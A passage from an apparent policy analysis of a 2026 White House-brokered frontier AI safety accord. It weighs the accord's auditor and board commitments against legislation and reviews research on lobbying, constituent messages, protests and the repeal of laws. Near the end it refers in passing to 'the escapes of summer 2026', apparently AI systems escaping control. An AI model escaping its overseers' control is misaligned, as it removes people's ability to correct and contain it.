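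Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, in a report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, since the 2023 pledges had no deadlines, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 if it names the auditor.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. If an auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own advice. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire a firm in December and wait years for a report without missing a deadline.

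The commitments don't define "auditor", so a developer could choose an accounting firm with no experience of AI, or a specialist firm that gets most of its income from that developer. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have the government license verifiers, but under the accord each developer can pick and pay its own. The commitments also don't specify how much access an auditor gets. An auditor who reads only policy documents will learn much less than one who can test an unreleased model and interview staff.

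Of the five commitments, only the plan for technical controls has to be announced. Companies could keep the standards, the audit reports and the committee's conclusions private. The White House has not set a consequence for missing a date. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a board meeting, in wording The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted.

### A first step or a substitute for law

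The accord's clearest advantage is its speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Models may change several times in that time, and companies can adjust their own controls faster than Congress can amend a statute.

Defenders also argue that the people who build the models know best how to control them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a largely positive step toward an industry standard but says it leaves questions open. Expertise is a good reason to involve companies in writing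 the rules, but it doesn't explain why they should also judge their own compliance.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as more final, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Biden White House had also called its 2023 commitments a first step, and Congress has still not followed them with legislation.

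Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Some campaigners had already gone back to appealing to the public. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the October newsletter that covered the accord, also announced Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI development.

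Critics also worry that the accord will take the place of legislation. On the day the companies signed, Senators Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks on a frontier AI bill had stalled. The accord can't have caused that, because the talks were already in trouble, but it gave reluctant legislators something to cite as a reason not to pass a law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse, and quotes Speaker Mike Johnson saying that technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals "obsolete".

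The accord did not stop legislators from writing bills, since the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals both appeared after the signing. It is more likely to displace legislation when those bills come up for a vote. The January deadlines fall within weeks of the new Congress's first meeting, so a senator who wants to wait can cite the newly hired auditors as a reason. Companies that fear a law also have the most reason to keep their promises during those weeks, so even if all six meet the deadlines, that will be weak evidence of how they would behave after the bills failed.

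### How easily each part could end

Trump or any successor could revoke the June order with a signature. Because the framework is secret, officials could also change it or stop using it without telling the public.

The power to restrict exports is more durable because it comes from Congress. A later president could use it against a model even if the June order were no longer in force. It is a doubtful legal basis for a general system of approving releases, since courts may require Congress to authorize so large a power explicitly. Courts would rule on this only if a company sued, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to comply.

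The accord is the easiest part to end, because each company can leave on its own. Trump could dissolve the task force or stop calling meetings. The next president would inherit promises made to a predecessor, and no official would be required to check them.

Some of what the companies build might outlast the accord. An internal team has staff and a budget, and a board committee may be embarrassing to abolish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also usually need outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice, even without the accord. The promise of an outside auditor may be a larger change for Meta, which refused to sign the code.

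By February 2027 an observer should be able to check several things:

- whether each company has named its auditor, and what else that firm sells to the company;
- whether the auditor can test models before release, including those that only employees use;
- whether the minimum standards are public and identify any result that would delay a model;
- whether the board committees have met, and whether their members are independent of the chief executive;
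- whether the White House publicly names any company that missed a date.

Developers' disclosures under S.B. 53 may help with the first two. The most informative event would be an auditor finding a serious fault in a model shortly before its planned release. If the company delayed the model and explained why, the accord would have changed its behavior at some commercial cost. But the public may never hear of such a finding, because the companies have not promised to publish them.

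## What larger studies of lobbying, protest and repeal found

In each AI case, insiders, campaigners and companies were active at the same time, so nobody can tell what would have happened without one of them. Researchers studying other subjects have had more evidence. Some have followed dozens of issues at a time, and others have randomly chosen which legislators would hear from a lobbyist or a constituent. Most of this work covers American legislatures, and its subjects have little to do with AI.

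### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that the aim is usually to help these legislators act rather than to change minds. A legislator cares about many issues but has little time and few staff. When a lobbyist supplies research, draft text or a count of likely votes, progress on that issue takes less work, so the legislator does more about it.

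As an invented example, suppose an amendment on AI testing would take 60 hours to prepare and a sympathetic member's office has only 20 to spare. The member will probably drop the idea. If an advocacy group does 45 hours of the work, the office can do the remaining 15 and the member can go ahead. An opponent has no use for this help, and an indifferent member would rather spend those 15 hours on something else.

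On this account, trying to persuade a legislator makes sense only if the legislator has a weak opinion, a public vote will decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. These conditions are seldom all met, because legislators settle much of a bill's content in committee or in private.

Hall and Deardorff built their theory to fit earlier researchers' findings and did not test it on new data. The theory describes some of the AI cases well. ControlAI helped draft a shutdown amendment for Alex Sobel, who was willing to propose one, and Charbel's "useful assistant" does much the same for officials. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) offers more recent support from environmental, health, immigration and trade policy in Congress. Conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from conservative districts, and lobbying had a modest effect on votes, mostly moving members toward their own districts'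 opinions. But the study used campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it provides little evidence about groups that lobby without giving money.

If the theory is right, insider access works only while allies hold office, and it favors groups that can afford to give legislators the most help. An AI company can lend a friendly legislator more engineers and lawyers than a nonprofit can.

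### Four experiments that found no effect

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbying persuades legislators. They worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and randomly chose which legislators received information on which bills.

The first experiment covered 81 legislators in a Southern state and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed 22 of the 24 members assigned to him in person. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave another group the same information. The researchers counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills.

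| Who provided the information | Share of cases in which a legislator cosponsored the bill | Difference from no briefing, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | – |
| The veteran | 13.5% | 1.2 points lower (standard error 2.1) |
| The staff member | 26.7% | 4.0 points higher (standard error 3.1) |

Camp and his co-authors conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. The raw figures suggest this, but the staff member had by chance received some of the more popular bills. After adjusting for this, the remaining difference of 4 points could easily be luck. The better evidence comes from an earlier experiment with the same staff member, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

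The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature. A college's lobbyist and the president of a college association sent about 200 members information on education funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. Hardly anyone did, and in the last experiment no legislator in either group posted.

These results are weaker evidence against insider access than they may seem. Three of the four experiments relied mainly on email and measured the effect by counting tweets. The lobbyists also got involved when the bills were largely finished, whereas RAND made its suggestions while officials were still writing Biden's order. Random assignment sends lobbyists to allies and opponents alike, but Hall and Deardorff expect lobbying to work mainly on allies. The researchers also left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of the random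 assignment.

Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments, which had different results. Yan found that a call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for the policy by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of making the case in the capitol. The dinner result fits Charbel's advice to build trust before asking for anything.

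Advocates' arguments may matter too. *Exploiting Information Power*, a draft textbook chapter, describes how the sociologist Paul Burstein followed a random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90. Proposals were more likely to become law when supporters argued at hearings that the remedy would work, and when advocates brought more evidence. Arguments about the seriousness of the problem made no measurable difference. Only 27 of the proposals got a hearing, and members may already have accepted that the problems those proposals addressed were serious.

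Opponents in Burstein's sample seldom disputed the problem, but nearly four-fifths of them attacked the proposed solution. When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he likewise agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but rejected the bill's way of preventing one. Campaigners who have convinced a politician that AI is dangerous may therefore still have most of their work ahead of them, because they also need to win support for a specific solution.

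### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Butler and Miller (2022) point out in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying to whether bills pass, partly because few legislatures record which groups took which side. The largest attempt covered 98 issues. To avoid choosing only well-known issues, the researchers asked selected lobbyists which issue they had most recently raised with Congress, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010). UNC Endeavors reported that the team interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

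*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns it studied changed nothing. Resources such as money, staff and members explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that wealthy groups pushing for change tended to provoke opposition from other wealthy groups. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. The richer side was defending existing policy on seven of these, and it succeeded on six.

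The president's position affected outcomes more than money did. When the administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that existing policy would survive for two years fell from 88 percent to 29 percent. When the administration defended existing policy, the reformers' estimated chance of winning even a modest change fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 12 and 18 issues. They still suggest that President Trump's opposition is a greater obstacle to a federal AI law than the industry's super PACs, whose spending the safety side has roughly matched.

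Existing policy has an advantage over proposed changes, which helps a law's opponents before it passes and its supporters afterward. This advantage worked against Senator Wiener until S.B. 53 became law in September 2025. Since then it has worked against those who want to override the law, and Congress has not passed any of their proposals.

When policy changed, large changes were more common than small ones. This seems to conflict with the advice to ask for modest measures first, but it doesn't prove that bold requests do better, because the researchers graded how much policy changed and not how much each group had asked for.

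### Emails and telephone calls

Experiments on contact from constituents have had more encouraging results. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), he randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive either emails from the coalition's supporters or none, then tracked their votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that an average of about three emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails on one bill may be unusual.

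Bergan and Rick Cole ran a similar test in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to adopt policies against bullying. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reported that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Extra calls made no difference, and the effect did not vary detectably by party or by how safe the legislator's seat was.

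Few voters follow bills like these two, and Bergan expects smaller effects on famous or partisan issues. Members of Congress are also harder to sway with messages, since each received 1,000 to 1,500 a week in 2013. The forum post estimates that changing the result of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress (range 810,000 to 17 million). These are rough guesses extrapolated from two experiments, each on a single bill.

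ControlAI's experience in Britain was closer to the more pessimistic findings, since its supporters' emails won very few signatures from politicians. But these were signatures rather than votes, and the emails weren't about a bill close to passing. Constituents' messages probably have the most effect in a state legislature, shortly before a vote on a bill that hardly anyone else has written about, and many state AI bills fit that description.

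Messages to legislators may lose influence when they take little effort to send. A letter once showed that a voter cared enough to write it. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* examines what happens when technology removes most of that effort. Chatbots that write a personal letter in seconds will make it even harder for legislators to tell which voters care.

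Campaigners can get supporters to act on a heated issue. *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* (Baron, Foos and colleagues, 2021) reports a large experiment with an anti-Brexit campaign in Britain. Emails led supporters to press their legislators, and receiving an email mattered more than its content. These findings don't show whether the legislators changed their minds.

Wording mattered more in American experiments on climate change. As 50CAN recounts, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails to 101,451 people. Paragraphs about threats to the recipients' health or food moved their opinions toward environmental protection but cut petition signatures by 13 and 15 percent. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures. Levine and Kline thought the threats made people feel short of time and money. The problem may also apply to groups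 that warn of extinction from AI, but extinction is a different kind of threat, so they would need to run their own test.

Slow local organizing has better evidence behind it than most tactics because researchers have repeated the experiment. In a randomized trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organizers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents to reduce alcohol sales to young people. Police and sellers changed their practices. In a second trial, in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, organizing cut alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers by 18 percentage points. The closest match in AI is the opposition to data centers, where residents also deal with officials they can meet in person, whereas a campaign for a federal testing law has no such local target.

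### Protests on Belgian television

In spring 2015, Wouters and Walgrave visited 269 Belgian politicians, including ministers and party leaders, and showed each of them two invented news reports. Each lasted about a minute and showed a march for clearer and more humane asylum rules. The demand stayed the same while the researchers varied the march itself:

- it drew 500 people or more than 5,000;
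- the marchers had one message, or some of them wanted to talk about peace in Syria;
- they were calm, or they broke shop windows and fought with police;
- they had already planned another march, or they had not.

Afterward, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it, and whether they might act on it. Large numbers and a single message each raised all three ratings by about 0.3 or 0.4 points. Peaceful behavior raised agreement by a similar amount but didn't affect the other two ratings. Plans for another march had no clear effect. A march with all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none.

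Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more than the features of the march. The most sympathetic kind of politician would rate agreement at about 8.6 and the least sympathetic at about 2.4, whatever the march looked like. But politicians on the left and right responded to the march's features in much the same way.

The experiment covered one country and one issue, and politicians who say they might ask a question in parliament may not do so. Leuschner (2024) notes that few studies have measured politicians' immediate reactions to different kinds of protest, so these findings need more replication. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protests would have more effect on newer issues, where politicians have not yet formed firm opinions. AI may have been such an issue in 2023, but politicians have since taken sides.

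The findings are discouraging for AI protesters, whose largest marches have drawn hundreds of people. A wider movement would draw more people but could lose the single message. The Belgian marchers lost sympathy when windows were broken. This doesn't contradict the experiments on the radical flank effect, which measured support for a separate, moderate group.

Pressure can also affect what legislators do without changing how they vote. Hall and Deardorff expect that once voters seem to care, a legislator who already agrees with the campaigners will work harder and a firm opponent will go quiet. An experiment that records only votes would miss both effects.

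### When nobody is watching

Direct comparisons of the two routes are rare. De Bruycker and Beyers found that neither inside nor outside tactics were inherently more successful in EU lawmaking. They concluded that the result depends on circumstances, such as how much support a group's position already has. Going public with an unpopular demand mostly draws attention to its unpopularity. Because groups choose their own tactics, a study like this can't fully separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of the kind of dispute in which groups use it.

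Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives a reason why public attention matters. It compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers affect many workers, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so company managers largely got the rules they wanted. Managers relied on their expertise and on legislators' deference more than on campaign donations. They had a harder time on subjects that voters do follow, such as executive pay.

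Some of the AI record fits this pattern. In California, companies won their last cuts to S.B. 53 in the final weeks of the session, when few people were following the details. The moratorium on state laws lost 99 to 1 after parents, musicians and governors had made it notorious. S.B. 1047 fits less well, because it was the most famous AI bill in the country and the companies still got the veto they wanted. But polls suggested few voters had settled views on it, so it may have been famous mainly among people who worked in technology, politics or film.

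Baumgartner and his co-authors found almost no correlation between how much attention an issue got and whether policy changed. Attention brings in opponents as well as supporters, so it can produce a stalemate as easily as a law. Culpepper's claim is about who benefits from a decision, so this finding doesn't refute it.

### Why some rules last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower tracked American executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order when their politics were far from those of the president who had signed it. Biden's AI order, which Trump rescinded along with dozens of others, is a typical case. Counting revocations understates how many orders fail, because officials can also stop carrying out an order without revoking it.

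Statutes are safer but can still be undone. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programs end more often than is commonly assumed, and that the risk rises as the party balance in Congress shifts away from what it was when the program was created. A frontier AI law that Democrats passed in 2027 with a handful of Republican votes would be at risk after the next big Republican win. The comparison fits CAISI better than a disclosure law, because Congress can end a program by not funding it, while a duty on companies costs the government little.

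Some laws become harder to repeal over time because they create groups that defend them, a process political scientists call policy feedback. Social Security is the standard American example. It gave retired people an income to protect and more time for politics, and they became one of the groups legislators are most reluctant to offend.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why this happens to only some reforms. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around the new rules. Soon hardly anyone with influence wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. But it left Congress's tax committees and the lobbyists around them in place, and the taxpayers who benefited had no organization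 of their own. Later Congresses restored many of the breaks. Patashnik chose a few reforms and studied them closely, so the book explains how reforms survive but can't show how often they do.

Frontier AI laws are more like the tax reform, because their main beneficiaries will never know that a law prevented a disaster. Nobody outside the government stood to lose anything from the repeal of Biden's reporting duty, so nobody fought hard to keep it. A law that requires outside audits would create a profession with a reason to defend it. This is an advantage of the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, whatever their audits find. But auditors would also have a reason to defend easy, profitable audits, and might oppose a stricter law that replaced them with government inspectors.

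Disclosure laws may have another protection against repeal. *Incremental Lobby Reform*, a history of state rules on lobbying, suggests that laws about how officials do their jobs may have a "unique immunity from repeal". S.B. 53 regulates companies, not officials, so it may not share this immunity, but a legislator who wanted to repeal it would still have to explain why the public should know less about AI companies.

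### Fast technology and few companies

Most of the 98 issues that Baumgartner's team studied involved at least six years of lobbying. Six years before the escapes of summer 2026, OpenAI had just introduced GPT-3, which could write passable paragraphs. If campaigners need that long to pass an AI law, the systems they set out to regulate may no longer be in use.

Studies of repeal also count a law as surviving if it has not been repealed. An AI law could survive in that sense while developers learned to build dangerous models below its computing threshold. Legislators can let an agency update the threshold to prevent this, but a hostile administration could then use the same power to raise it. The parts of an AI law that most need updating are therefore hard to protect from political attack.

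The older findings are also harder to apply because AI has few leading developers. In most of these studies, many firms or groups compete for influence, and no single one is indispensable. Anthropic's objections alone reportedly helped to stall a Senate bill in October 2026. A few developers also control models that governments want to use and test, which gives them influence that doesn't depend on keeping voters uninformed. British ministers refused to legislate in a year when AI safety was constantly in the news, partly because they feared losing access to American models. The attention did nothing to reduce Britain's dependence on the companies, although under Culpepper's theory it should have weakened them.
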